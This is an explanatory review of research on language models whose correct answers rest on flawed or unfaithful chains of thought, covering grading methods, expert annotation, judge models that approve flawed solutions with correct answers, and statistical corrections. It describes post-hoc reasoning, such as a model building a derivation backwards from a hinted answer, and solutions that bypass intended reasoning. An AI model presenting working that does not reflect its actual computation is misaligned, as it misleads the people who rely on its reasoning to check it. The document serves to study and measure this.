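# Correct final answers resting on flawed intermediate reasoning in language models

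## What does it mean for a correct answer to rest on flawed reasoning?

A language model is a computer program that generates text. On problems that take several steps, most current models write out some working, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, applies the Pythagorean theorem, computes 25 + 144 = 169, takes the square root to get 13, and adds 5 + 12 + 13 to get 30 cm. Users can ask for working like this ("think step by step"), and developers can train models to produce it unprompted. It often improves accuracy. It also looks like a record of how the model got its answer, but it is much less certain that it is one.

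Most mathematics benchmarks use final-answer grading, which ignores the working. A script extracts the last answer from the response, puts it into a standard form and compares it with a reference answer, scoring one for a match and zero otherwise. This method is popular because it is efficient, cheap and fully automatic, as Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*. It doesn't work for proofs, which have no single final answer to compare. Developers also train models on the same score. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a baseline model with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so a lucky guess earned as much as a derivation.

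### Four combinations and one ratio

The answer can be right or wrong, and so can the steps. With the triangle, the four combinations look like this (the two wrong answers are hypothetical; the 16 cm mistake comes from Barez and colleagues):

| | Steps hold up | Steps contain a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Answer correct | Finds 13 cm for the third side; 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 | Writes 16 cm for the third side, then adds 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 |
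| Answer wrong | Derives 30 correctly, then reports 32 | Writes 16 cm for the third side; 5 + 12 + 16 = 33 |

Final-answer grading distinguishes the rows but not the columns. A response in the top left is a sound solution, meaning that its answer is correct and its steps establish that answer. A response in the top right is a flawed-but-correct solution, meaning that its final answer is correct but its steps contain at least one substantive flaw. Many papers call this a false positive because the grader passes it and arguably shouldn't.

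How common are these? The figure depends heavily on what one divides by. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, sort the output of small models into the same four boxes and then compute two ratios, both with the flawed-but-correct solutions on top. One divides by all solutions with wrong reasoning, and measures how often a model recovers from a bad step. The other divides by all solutions with a correct answer:

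$$\text{flawed share} = P(\text{flawed} \mid \text{correct answer}) = \frac{\text{flawed-but-correct solutions}}{\text{all solutions with a correct answer}}$$

The flawed share is the number to want if the worry is "this model got the answer right; should I believe the working?"

A set of real counts shows how much the denominator matters. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, collected chains of thought from four models on questions in logic, general facts, mathematics and biology, and two experts labelled each chain "faithful" or "unfaithful". Among the correct answers they counted 605 faithful chains and 185 unfaithful ones; among the wrong answers, 189 and 204. Those 185 cases are 23% of the correct answers, 48% of the unfaithful chains and 16% of everything. A headline could honestly carry any of the three. (Their label isn't quite "flawed", so the 23% is a lesson in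 arithmetic here and not an estimate of the flawed share.)

Multiplying accuracy by one minus the flawed share gives the fraction of problems with both a correct answer and acceptable working. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) call this derivation-adjusted accuracy in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*. A model that scores 50% with a flawed share of 20% has a derivation-adjusted accuracy of 40%. The flawed share is calculated only from correct answers, so for a weak model it may be based on very few solutions. A model that answers only five problems correctly, two of them with flawed reasoning, has a flawed share of 40%.

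### Invalid, irrelevant and post-hoc steps

Reasoning can be flawed in several different ways. The plainest is an invalid step, one that is false or doesn't follow. Mang and colleagues illustrate it with an old arithmetic joke that simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the 6 in the numerator and the 6 in the denominator. The answer is right, but the rule is invalid, since crossing out the 3s in 13/39 gives 1/9 when the true value is 1/3. Apart from trivial cases, the rule gives the right answer for only four fractions below one with two-digit numerators and denominators (16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98), so testing it on 16/64 alone would be badly misleading.

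An irrelevant step is true, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. For example, the triangle solution could include the fact that the two acute angles add up to 90 degrees without ever using it. Barez and colleagues suggest testing for irrelevance by replacing the statement with its negation and seeing whether the conclusion changes. Irrelevant steps are mostly harmless, but when they take the place of a needed argument, a quick reader may not notice that the argument is missing. Benchmarks that grade individual steps tend to distinguish between types of flaws. PRMBench, which *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) uses for its experiments, scores redundant steps separately from logically invalid ones.

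A post-hoc step is one that the model writes to justify an answer it had already settled on. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues in which the prompt posed a trigonometry problem and added the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote a multi-step derivation that ended in 4. When the experimenters traced the internal computation, they found that the model had worked backwards, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because it needed that value to reach 4. A step is post-hoc because of when and why the model wrote it, regardless of whether the step is true or relevant, and the text often doesn't reveal this. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a milder version from Boppana and colleagues, "performative" text that a model keeps generating long after it has settled on its answer.

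### Validity and faithfulness

The literature uses the terms "validity" and "faithfulness", though not always carefully, to distinguish the problem with invalid steps from the problem with post-hoc ones. A chain of thought is valid if its steps are true and follow from one another, which a competent mathematician can check from the text alone. It is faithful if its steps reflect the computation that produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a response as faithful when information flows from the prompt through the chain of thought to the answer, and as unfaithful when some of it goes directly from the prompt to the answer.

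A written step can be valid without the model using it, and a model can use a step that is invalid. Wang, Alazali and Zhong built a toy case that illustrates the first possibility. Their models learn to write lines such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96, with arithmetic modulo 97, so that −1 becomes 96. The line is valid, but a model could compute the 96 either from its own middle expression or directly from the original one. On clean data both methods produce identical text, so the experimenter has to intervene to tell them apart. If they overwrite the 18 with 50, a model that relies on its written step will answer 31, while a model that skips it will still answer 96.

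Something similar can happen when a large model recalls an answer. Mang and colleagues made a small model answer a contest problem with no working at all, and the correct answer, 809, turned up among its 64 top-ranked guesses. That is some way short of knowing the answer, but it shows how a model could have 809 partly in hand before it writes a line. If it then wrote a flawless derivation of 809, a grader would find nothing wrong, and the derivation might have contributed nothing. Barez and colleagues also describe a case of plain addition. Claude 3.5 Haiku, asked how it had computed 36 + 59, described the usual method of adding digits and carrying the one. The method is valid and does give 95. Internally, the model had partly relied on something closer to a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60. (Strictly, this was an explanation on request and not a chain of thought written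 beforehand.)

An example from Mang and colleagues shows the reverse case, an invalid derivation that the model did rely on. Each round of a process reflects a point in the x-axis, shifts it up by 2, and reflects it in the y-axis. The model had to find where the point started, given that it was at (−7, −1) after six rounds. It reversed the three moves correctly but counted each move as a whole round, so it undid only two rounds when it believed it had undone six. Its answer, (−7, −1), is still correct because every two rounds return any point to its starting position. The model's text gives no sign that it noticed this.

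Nobody looked inside the model when it produced the point-reflection solution, so its faithfulness is an inference. The inference is reasonable because a reader who follows the written steps literally, including the mistake, arrives at the model's answer. In the triangle solution with the 16 cm side, following the steps literally gives a perimeter of 33, but the model wrote 30. The 13 cm side needed to get 30 must have come from computation that the model didn't write down. Both solutions are invalid and would get full marks, but the point-reflection solution is probably faithful and the triangle solution is not.

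Shen and colleagues found that the distinction matters in practice. They tested two versions of judge models (language models that assess another model's solution), one that looked for errors in individual steps and one that looked for unfaithfulness. The second version agreed better with the human labels in 14 of 16 pairings of model and dataset. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the human annotators worked from a similar description of unfaithfulness and could see only the text. The sign of unfaithfulness they recorded most often was a skipped step, which is at least as much a gap in validity.

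The word "faithful" can mislead anyone comparing these papers, because they define it differently. One of the two definitions in Wang, Alazali and Zhong requires only that the chain match the correct one, which is a definition of validity. Barez and colleagues call four conditions jointly necessary for a faithful chain and include logical soundness among them, although they also say soundness is not a strict requirement because a model can itself reason incorrectly. According to work reviewed in *Lie to Me* (2026), even measures aimed at the model's internal process can disagree on the same data. Checking whether the answer is correct does not resolve the difficulty either, because *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear association between correctness and its overall measure of unfaithfulness.

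### Which flaws count?

In the 16/64 example and the point-reflection problem, the model reaches the answer through the error. Many other errors play no part in reaching the answer. Mang and colleagues describe a model that computes x = −5 instead of 5 on a question that asks only for |x|, so the error doesn't affect the answer. They also describe a model that checks that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3 and concludes that it is even for every n. The claim is true, but the model omits the one-line proof (n² + n equals n(n + 1), and one of two consecutive integers must be even).

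Researchers disagree about whether minor errors and skipped steps make a solution flawed, and their choice affects the share of solutions they report as flawed. Mang and colleagues count both, as two of the six types in their classification. Wang, Yang and colleagues let their annotators disregard minor errors that don't affect the final answer, but they do count skipping essential steps. The audit instructions in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) are stricter and treat a solution as flawed if any earlier step is invalid or unsupported.

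Ren and colleagues also ask whether a solution used the kind of reasoning the problem was meant to test. One of their examples asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimated the sixth root at about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues class this as a hack because a numerical search replaced the intended number theory. But the 32-digit number has only one prime factorisation, so a matching product proves the answer correct. The solution therefore seems mathematically sound, even though the model may well have avoided the reasoning the problem was meant to test.

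Outside mathematics, it is harder to tell whether reasoning is flawed. One question in the dataset of Shen and colleagues is what "coma" originally stood for. The model wrote that the word comes from Greek, where it meant deep sleep, and concluded that it never stood for anything, which is the correct option. The annotators marked the reasoning chain unfaithful because it overturned its earlier reasoning without explanation. Many readers would probably still accept the inference, because a word that English borrowed whole from Greek is not an acronym.

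### Three explanations to test

Suppose a careful study reports a flawed share of 25%. What would account for it?

The most worrying explanation is a systematic shortcut. The model reaches the answer by some repeatable method, such as recall or search, that bypasses the reasoning the problem calls for, and the written steps accompany the answer without producing it. Researchers in neuro-symbolic learning, which combines neural networks with explicit logical rules, already use the term "reasoning shortcut" for a solution that fits the training labels but assigns the wrong meanings to the intermediate concepts. If language models do something comparable, the same kinds of flaw should recur across attempts, models should often be able to answer correctly without any working, and accuracy should fall on problems where the shortcut no longer gives the right result.

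Another possible explanation is random error. Long derivations contain mistakes, and occasionally a mistake cancels out or doesn't affect the answer. This explains harmless slips quite well, but it is a weaker explanation when the answer depends on the error, because a random error is unlikely to produce the right answer. Answers on the AIME, an American mathematics contest that many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a derivation that had gone wrong and was equally likely to end on any of them would reach the right answer one time in a thousand. With four multiple-choice options it would do so one time in four, which makes chance a plausible explanation again.

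A third possible explanation is that the solutions are mostly fine and the grading is strict. A skipped step doesn't show that the model guessed, since textbook authors skip steps too. If this explanation is right, most of the flagged flaws should be omissions rather than false statements, graders with different instructions should disagree about them, and a model should usually be able to fill in the gap when asked. All three explanations can hold within a single dataset, since one solution may rely on a recalled answer while another leaves out a line of proof. The important question is how much of the flawed share each explanation accounts for.

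## How do researchers detect flawed steps, and how far can the counts be trusted?

Researchers have to decide which solutions are flawed before they can estimate how many of the flaws come from shortcuts, random error or strict grading. For some factual questions, a program can check each step against a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as links between entities. For most mathematics and science, experts or a second language model must read the solutions.

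### Experts who mark the first error

*PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows how the expert version works. Its problems come from four public sets that range from grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) through competition problems (MATH) to olympiad level (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). Twelve open models generated the solutions. Because some models write many short lines and others a few long paragraphs, another model re-split every solution into steps of comparable size. The benchmark holds 3,400 solutions, and exactly half have a correct final answer. That balance is artificial, but it doesn't distort the share of correct answers that rest on flawed steps, which is calculated only within the correct half.

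The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had to pass an examination first. For each solution, they marked the earliest step that contained an error or reported no error. They stopped at the earliest error because later steps are hard to classify. For example, if a model finds x = 2 when x is really 3, and then does correct algebra with the 2, it is unclear whether the later steps are right or wrong.

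In *ProJudge*, Ai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had six annotators with at least undergraduate training label every step despite that difficulty. The annotators worked through 2,400 solutions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, and produced 50,118 labels. For each wrong step, they also chose one of seven error types and explained the cause. This gives a much better picture of the kinds of mistakes models make. Either protocol is enough to measure the flawed share, which depends only on whether each solution contains at least one error.

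Even the doctoral-level annotators hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so Zheng and colleagues gave them the reference solution but told them to still check the model's steps one by one. Seeing the reference could bias the labels in either direction. An annotator might distrust a valid method because it differs from the reference, or check the steps less carefully because the final answer matches.

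Three experts labeled each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and, if needed, a fifth joined until three labels matched. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of all solutions because no three of the five annotators agreed. They acknowledge that the discarded solutions may involve especially hard problems.

All of the discarded solutions would have counted as flawed in a simple vote between "flawed" and "sound". "No error" was one of the possible labels, and in a discarded solution it received at most two of the five votes. At least three annotators must therefore have marked an error, and they disagreed only about where it was. Among the solutions kept from Omni-MATH, the hardest set, erroneous ones also produced more disagreement, with the first three annotators agreeing immediately on only 48% of them, compared with 80% of the error-free ones.

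The discards probably make the flawed share look too low, but it is hard to say by how much because the 30% covers both correct and wrong answers. Suppose 25% of the surviving solutions with correct answers are flawed. If annotators had discarded 10% of the correct-answer solutions, and all of those were flawed, the true share would be 0.9 × 25% + 10% = 32.5%. With 30% discarded, it would be 47.5%. These are upper limits, since three annotators who each object to a different step may all be mistaken. The benchmark's published shares, which range from 3.5% on GSM8K to 51.8% on Omni-MATH, are uncertain for the same reason.

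### What counts as a flaw

ProcessBench's instructions to annotators list mathematical errors (such as a wrong calculation), logical errors (such as an unwarranted assumption), conceptual errors, and completeness errors, meaning a missing condition or justification that affects whether the solution is valid. Annotators could also use their own expertise, and they didn't have to record which kind of error they found. As a result, the published labels can't be used to count how many flawed solutions would remain after removing those whose only fault was a missing justification.

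Ren and colleagues use three questions to judge whether a solution used the skill that the problem was meant to test. They ask whether a shortcut replaces an essential step or an incidental one, whether it bypasses the skill or exercises it in a different way, and whether the reasoning establishes the answer or only shows that a guess fits some of the conditions. They stress that the same technique can pass or fail depending on its role. Trying out candidate roots is fine if trial is an accepted method and the candidates cover every possibility. Recalling an answer and checking it against one condition fails if other answers would also satisfy that condition.

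The first of these questions requires a judgement that the other criteria don't. A typical problem doesn't specify which skill it tests, so two experts could agree that every line of a solution is true and still disagree about whether it bypassed that skill. The questions can also have conflicting answers. The numerical search for six consecutive primes arguably fails the first two and passes the third, but Ren and colleagues count it as a hack on all three.

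The table applies three sets of criteria to examples of this kind. The entries are inferences from the published definitions, except for Ren and colleagues' own verdict on the primes.

| Solution with a correct answer | Zheng and colleagues | Wang, Yang and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | Flawed | Not flawed | Not flawed |
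| Checks n² + n for three values and concludes that it is always even | Flawed | Flawed | Flawed |
| Finds six consecutive primes by numerical search | Probably not flawed | Probably not flawed | Flawed |
| Quotes a correct formula that the problem asks the solver to derive | Depends on the annotator | Depends on the annotator | Flawed |

In a hypothetical set of 100 solutions with correct answers, twelve contain only a harmless slip like the one in the first row, nine leave out an essential argument, five use a conclusive numerical search, and 74 have no flaws. Zheng and colleagues' criteria would give a flawed share of 21%, Wang, Yang and colleagues' would give 9%, and Ren and colleagues' would give 14%. The criteria can't all be ranked by strictness, because Ren and colleagues would flag the five searches, which ProcessBench annotators would probably accept, but not the twelve slips, which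 those annotators would flag. The rates can't be converted to a single scale without knowing how many flaws of each type there were.

Studies also use different models and problems, so a gap between two published rates could have several causes. Comparisons within one study, where the criterion stays fixed, are much more reliable.

### Which text to grade

The solutions in ProcessBench came from models that write fairly short working, averaging between five and nine steps. Newer reasoning models first produce long working, in which they try approaches, identify mistakes and backtrack, and then write a tidier solution for the user. Counting flaws in the long working requires deciding whether a corrected mistake counts, for example when a model writes that 7 × 8 = 54, corrects it to 56 two lines later and uses 56 from then on.

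Under a literal reading of the earliest-error rule, the 54 counts as an error. But the answer never depended on it, and a reader who follows the argument to its end finds nothing wrong. A sensible rule would count an error only if the model never withdraws it, or withdraws it but keeps using something derived from it. To apply that rule, an annotator would have to trace which later steps depend on which earlier ones, which is demanding over many pages of working.

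The alternative is to grade only the tidy solution, which avoids penalising a model for mistakes it caught but can hide how it found the answer. Ren and colleagues quote one model that wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed" before proposing a candidate and checking it. A tidy solution could leave that sentence out and start from the candidate. Grading the long working therefore tends to overstate the flawed share, while grading only the tidy solution tends to understate it, at least when the flaw is a guess.

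Researchers can't read the full working of many commercial models, because the developer releases only a summary. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, had to use such summaries when they studied how closed models grade solutions, and they warn that a summary may not reflect the underlying computation. Summaries are especially poor evidence about gaps, because a missing step may have been skipped by the model or left out of the summary. A false statement in a summary is slightly more informative, but the summarising could still have introduced it. These problems affect any comparison between an open model's full working and a closed model's summary.

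### Judge models and correct answers

Expert reading is slow and expensive, so most large counts come from judge models. The researcher gives the judge the problem, the solution and instructions, and the judge returns a verdict, often with the location of the first error. Researchers can also use a process reward model, which developers train specifically to score each step, as a judge by rejecting any solution whose lowest-scoring step falls below some threshold.

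A good score on ProcessBench doesn't establish that a judge can find flaws behind a correct answer. OpenAI's o1-mini, the best of the models that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2024, averaged 87.9 on a measure that balances accuracy on erroneous and error-free solutions. But only 521 of the benchmark's 2,221 erroneous solutions (23%) have a correct final answer. In the other 1,700, a judge that solves the problem itself can tell that there is an error to look for because its answer differs from the solution's.

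Sun and colleagues built a dataset to test exactly that. They call it VAIR, for "valid answer, invalid reasoning". They started from mathematics problems with sound solutions and damaged the solutions while keeping the correct answer. The damage took four forms:

- deleting a premise from the question, so that the solution relies on information nobody supplied
- shuffling the order of the steps
- deleting an essential step
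- replacing the argument with a circular one that simply asserts the answer in grand language

This produced 1,001 flawed-but-correct solutions, which the researchers checked by hand. Nine reasoning models then graded them from 0 to 3, where 3 meant entirely correct with no flaws in the reasoning. In one of the worked examples in the instructions, a solution with shuffled steps received a 1. Any grade below 3 counted as detecting the flaw. For comparison, the models also solved the original problems and graded both the undamaged solutions and solutions with wrong reasoning and wrong answers. Sun and colleagues gave the same kinds of task to 195 American adults, using only grade-school problems.

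| Task | People | Nine reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 80.8% | 94.7% or higher |
| Accept a sound solution | 83.1% | 90.5% or higher |
| Reject a flawed solution with a wrong answer | 80.3% | 97.4% or higher |
| Reject a flawed solution with a correct answer | 74.5% | 25.2% to 83.4% |

The models' scores fall sharply only in the last row. OpenAI's o1 did worst, at 25.2%, and GPT-5 scored 51.6%. The largest drop from solving to grading was 73 percentage points. Newer models did better. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 83.4%, but still gave full marks to about one damaged solution in six. People did only 6 points worse at grading these solutions than at solving the problems. The comparison with the models isn't quite even, because the models also graded solutions to harder problems from MATH and scored lower on those.

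Sun and colleagues tested whether the models had caught the wrong-answer solutions just because a language model had written them in a recognisable style. They generated 240 new wrong-answer solutions that imitated the style of the originals, and five frontier models still rejected between 89% and nearly 100% of them. Process reward models showed the same weakness as the general judges. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, for example, flagged 94% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 68% of those with correct answers.

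One plausible reason even specialised training doesn't help is the way steps are labelled. Human labels are expensive, so developers often create them automatically. They have a model continue many times from a given step and label the step good if the model usually reaches the correct answer. But a strong model can recover from a bad step or fill in a missing one, so a flawed step can get a good label. The judge is then trained on the assumption that steps leading to correct answers are sound, which is what it is supposed to test.

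The results vary a lot by type of flaw. Models mostly detected the circular arguments, many had trouble with shuffled steps, and all of them did poorly on missing steps. People also did poorly on missing steps, scoring close to chance. The missing-step results are harder to interpret because some graders would say that a missing step isn't much of a flaw. In one example, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution computes 60 − 20 = 40, then states that the distance between the stops is 25 miles without writing 40 − 15. DeepSeek-R1 pointed out the omission and called it minor. That judgment is a failure under Sun and colleagues' rubric, but plenty of teachers would agree with it.

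Even one of the circular examples is debatable. In a solution to a problem about toy cars and trucks, the student cites an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and asserts that there are 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks, crediting the student with reasoning equivalent to t + 2t = 60. Sun and colleagues correctly object that the student never wrote this equation, but the student did write that 20, doubled to give the number of cars, completes the set of 60. Astra's grading was generous but had some basis in the solution. So part of the measured weakness reflects a disagreement about grading standards, and the size of that part is unknown.

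Standards alone wouldn't explain everything, though. When Sun and colleagues examined the judges' chains of thought, they found that judges often solved the problem first and then used their answer to approve the solution. A language model classified these chains of thought, and it agreed with human labels about three times in four. In an experiment on four open models, they also took flawed solutions that a judge had accepted and added one to the final answer, changing nothing else. The judge then rejected between 51% and 87% of them, depending on the model. In a second version, they left the text unchanged and replaced only the model's internal activity at the position of the answer with activity recorded from the wrong-answer text. This reversed between 52% and 86% of the verdicts.

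This shows that the final answer affects the verdict, even though the judge was instructed to grade only the reasoning. It doesn't quite show that the judge had missed the planted flaw because the answer was correct. A final number that doesn't follow from the steps is a new flaw, and a judge could reject the altered solution for that reason while still missing the old one. Sun and colleagues report that judges explicitly identified a flaw more often after the answer was replaced, which supports their interpretation, but that evidence depends on the same imperfect classifier.

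Ren and colleagues hide the reference answer from their judge so that it won't automatically treat wrong answers as hacks. A pilot study in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* suggests that hiding the answer makes little difference. Four small models looked for bad steps in PRMBench solutions, once with the correct answer in the prompt and once without. The study tested each model on redundant steps, invalid steps, and a mixed category that includes missing conditions. The difference was not statistically significant in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and category. The exception was a slight improvement in how well DeepSeek-V4-Flash spotted redundant steps, and one such result in twelve tests could easily occur by chance.

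The most likely explanation is that the judges could already work out the answers, so being told them didn't help. If so, hiding the reference answer gives little protection against the bias that Sun and colleagues describe. The paper concludes more broadly that models' reasoning flaws don't come from uncertainty about the answer. The PRMBench experiment alone can't support that, because it tests how well models find errors in other solutions, not why they make errors themselves.

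Researchers also try to avoid having a model grade its own work. When Ren and colleagues built their first auditor, they had Claude check Gemini's solutions. Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter rule in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*. The judge must come from a different model family, so a different size or prompt of the same model wouldn't qualify. This should reduce errors that the solver and the judge share because of common training. It wouldn't remove a bias that all families share, and Sun and colleagues found a bias towards correct answers in models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

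### Correcting the count

An imperfect judge can still give a usable estimate if its error rates are known. Medical researchers use the Rogan–Gladen estimator to correct for these errors when they estimate how common a disease is from an unreliable test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same estimator to judge models.

Let p be the true flawed share. The judge's sensitivity, Se, is the fraction of flawed solutions it flags, and its specificity, Sp, is the fraction of sound solutions it leaves unflagged. The judge's flags come from two places. It correctly flags a fraction Se of the flawed solutions, and it wrongly flags a fraction 1 − Sp of the sound ones. The apparent rate is therefore

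$$a = Se \cdot p + (1 - Sp)(1 - p)$$

Multiplying out gives a = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1)p, and solving for p gives

$$p = \frac{a + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

This works only if Se + Sp is greater than 1, meaning that the judge does better than flagging at random. (Lee and colleagues write the formula for the share of *correct* responses, so their sensitivity corresponds to specificity here. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) has the same derivation.)

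A judge with a sensitivity (Se) of 0.6 and a specificity (Sp) of 0.9, which is realistic on the evidence so far, flags 60% of flawed solutions and 10% of sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 solutions with correct answers are flawed, it flags 60 of those and 90 of the 900 sound ones, so the measured share is 15% when the true share is 10%. If 400 are flawed, it flags 240 of those and 60 of the 600 sound ones, so the measured share is 30% when the true share is 40%.

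| True flawed share | Flawed solutions flagged | Sound solutions flagged | Apparent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 90 | 15% |
| 20% | 120 | 80 | 20% |
| 40% | 240 | 60 | 30% |

The same judge overcounts when flaws are rare and undercounts when they are common. The two errors cancel at a true share of

$$p^* = \frac{1 - Sp}{(1 - Se) + (1 - Sp)} = \frac{0.1}{0.4 + 0.1} = 20\%$$

When a judge misses many flaws, its reported rate is a lower bound only if the true rate is above the break-even point, where missed flaws and false alarms cancel out. Some researchers, including Ren and colleagues, infer a lower bound from the missed flaws alone. Ren and colleagues' published figures imply a specificity of about 0.83 and a break-even point of about 30%, so their judge should overcount wherever the true rate is lower than that.

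In the 10% case, 90 of the 150 flagged solutions are sound, so anyone who reads the flagged set to learn what flawed reasoning looks like will mostly read false alarms. The judge's errors also shrink differences between true shares, so that 10% and 40%, which are 30 points apart, appear only 15 points apart. Dividing the apparent difference by Se + Sp − 1, which is 0.5 here, restores the full difference but also doubles any error in the apparent rate.

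The error rates are themselves estimates, usually from a set of solutions that humans have labelled. If Sp were 0.85 instead of 0.90, an apparent share of 15% would correspond to a true share of zero, not 10%. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in their confidence intervals. If n is the number of solutions that the judge reads, and humans have labelled m_f flawed and m_s sound solutions to measure its error rates, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

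$$\frac{\dfrac{a(1-a)}{n} + p^2\,\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{m_f} + (1-p)^2\,\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_s}}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}$$

If a judge flags 15% of 1,000 solutions as flawed, and its error rates are estimated from 100 sound and 100 flawed solutions labelled by humans, the corrected estimate is 10%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0% to 22%, which is too wide to be of much use. Over 80% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the judge's specificity, because most of the solutions are sound and a small change in the false-alarm rate affects all of them. Labelling 1,000 sound solutions instead of 100 would narrow the interval to about 4% to 16%. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot to find out which kind of label would help most.

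The labelled solutions should all have correct answers, and their flaws should be ones that models make naturally. More labels won't help if they come from the wrong kind of solution. Suppose sensitivity is measured on flawed solutions with wrong answers, where judges do very well, and comes out at 0.97. With Sp = 0.9, an apparent share of 15% then becomes a corrected share of about 6%. If the judge's sensitivity on flawed solutions with correct answers is actually 0.52, about what GPT-5 scored on VAIR, the corrected share should be 12%. The labelled set can contain a higher proportion of flawed solutions than the set being judged, because Se is calculated only on flawed solutions and Sp only on sound ones.

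Discarding disputed cases causes a similar problem. Labels like ProcessBench's cover only solutions where three experts gave the same answer. Those are presumably the clearer cases, so a judge tested on them will look more accurate than it is on an unfiltered sample.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using one set of error rates for several models can bias comparisons between them, because a judge may be harsher on some models than on others. Suppose two models both have a true flawed share of 20%, but the judge's specificity is 0.9 on the first and only 0.8 on the second, which writes in a terse style. The apparent shares are 20% and 28%. Correcting both with a specificity of 0.9 gives 20% and 36%, which doubles the apparent gap even though the true shares are equal.

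A judge's accuracy can also vary with problem difficulty. Sun and colleagues found that judges missed more planted flaws on MATH than on the easier GSM8K. If judges also miss more natural flaws on harder problems, using a single sensitivity for both would underestimate the flawed share on hard problems and hide part of any increase with difficulty. A judge that also flags sound solutions because it can't follow them would raise the estimate, so each level of difficulty needs its own human labels.

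## How often does it happen in mathematics?

### Solutions read by people

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen et al., 2022) introduced Minerva, a language model that Google researchers had trained further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. The mid-sized version answered 27.6% of MATH problems correctly on a single attempt, when the best published score was 6.9%. The researchers read through Minerva's solutions to 100 randomly chosen problems, 20 from each of MATH's five difficulty levels. They counted a correct answer as a false positive if the reasoning was incomplete or incorrect.

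Overall, 8% of Minerva's correct answers came with flawed reasoning. The share was under 5% at difficulty levels 1 and 3, 10% at level 2, 15% at level 4 and 30% at level 5. These percentages would match samples of 20 correct answers per level, with 0, 2, 0, 3 and 6 flawed solutions at levels 1 to 5. That would make 11 flawed solutions in 100. The overall figure is lower because it weights each level by how often Minerva answered it correctly, and Minerva did better on easy problems. The samples are so small that six flawed solutions out of 20 are compatible with a true share anywhere from about 15% to 52%, and none out of 20 with a share as high as 16%.

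A better model can have a higher overall flawed share than Minerva even if its reasoning is no worse at any level, because more of its correct answers come from hard problems. If a model had Minerva's flawed share at every level but got as many hard problems right as easy ones, its overall flawed share would be 11%.

Two years later, the experts who annotated ProcessBench for Zheng and colleagues read far more solutions. They found flaws in 7 of 200 correct-answer solutions on GSM8K (3.5%), 94 of 500 on MATH (18.8%), 161 of 500 on OlympiadBench (32.2%) and 259 of 500 on Omni-MATH (51.8%). In more than half of the correct-answer solutions on Omni-MATH, the hardest set, at least three experts independently identified the same step as the first error. Sampling error is only about 4 points either way on the three harder sets, so it can't explain the rise.

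The solutions came from eight of Alibaba's Qwen models (from the Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Math families) and four of Meta's Llama models (Llama 3 and 3.1). All are now old, and none is a reasoning model that writes long working before it answers. No model had a notably higher flawed share than the others, and every model's share was higher on harder problems. Zheng and colleagues dropped four of the less accurate models from the two olympiad-level sets, so the high rates there don't come from the weakest models. They also chose solutions to keep the weakest and strongest models from dominating, so the 51.8% figure describes a mixture of models, not any one model.

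The sets differ in topic as well as difficulty. *Omni-MATH* (2024) reports that models were relatively good at algebra, calculus and number theory and noticeably worse at discrete mathematics, so the choice of topics may matter too.

On MATH, the flawed share was 8% in Minerva and 18.8% in ProcessBench. Some of the gap probably comes from problem difficulty, since the newer models in ProcessBench could solve more of the hard problems. But giving each difficulty level equal weight raises Minerva's share to only 11%. ProcessBench's annotators also counted errors that made no difference to the answer, and Minerva's readers may have ignored some of those. Chance could also explain much of the gap, because 11 flawed solutions in 100 are compatible with a true share of up to 19%.

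### Inequalities that have an answer

Olympiad inequalities are usually proof problems, with no final answer to grade. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) converts them into two kinds of problem that have one. In a bound problem, the model finds the best possible constant, such as the largest C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) holds for all positive a and b (the answer is 2). In a relation problem, it chooses which of ≤, ≥, =, < and > belongs between two expressions, or "none of the above". Medallists at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad wrote the 200 test problems specially for the resulting benchmark, IneqMath, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. A separate group of experts checked the problems.

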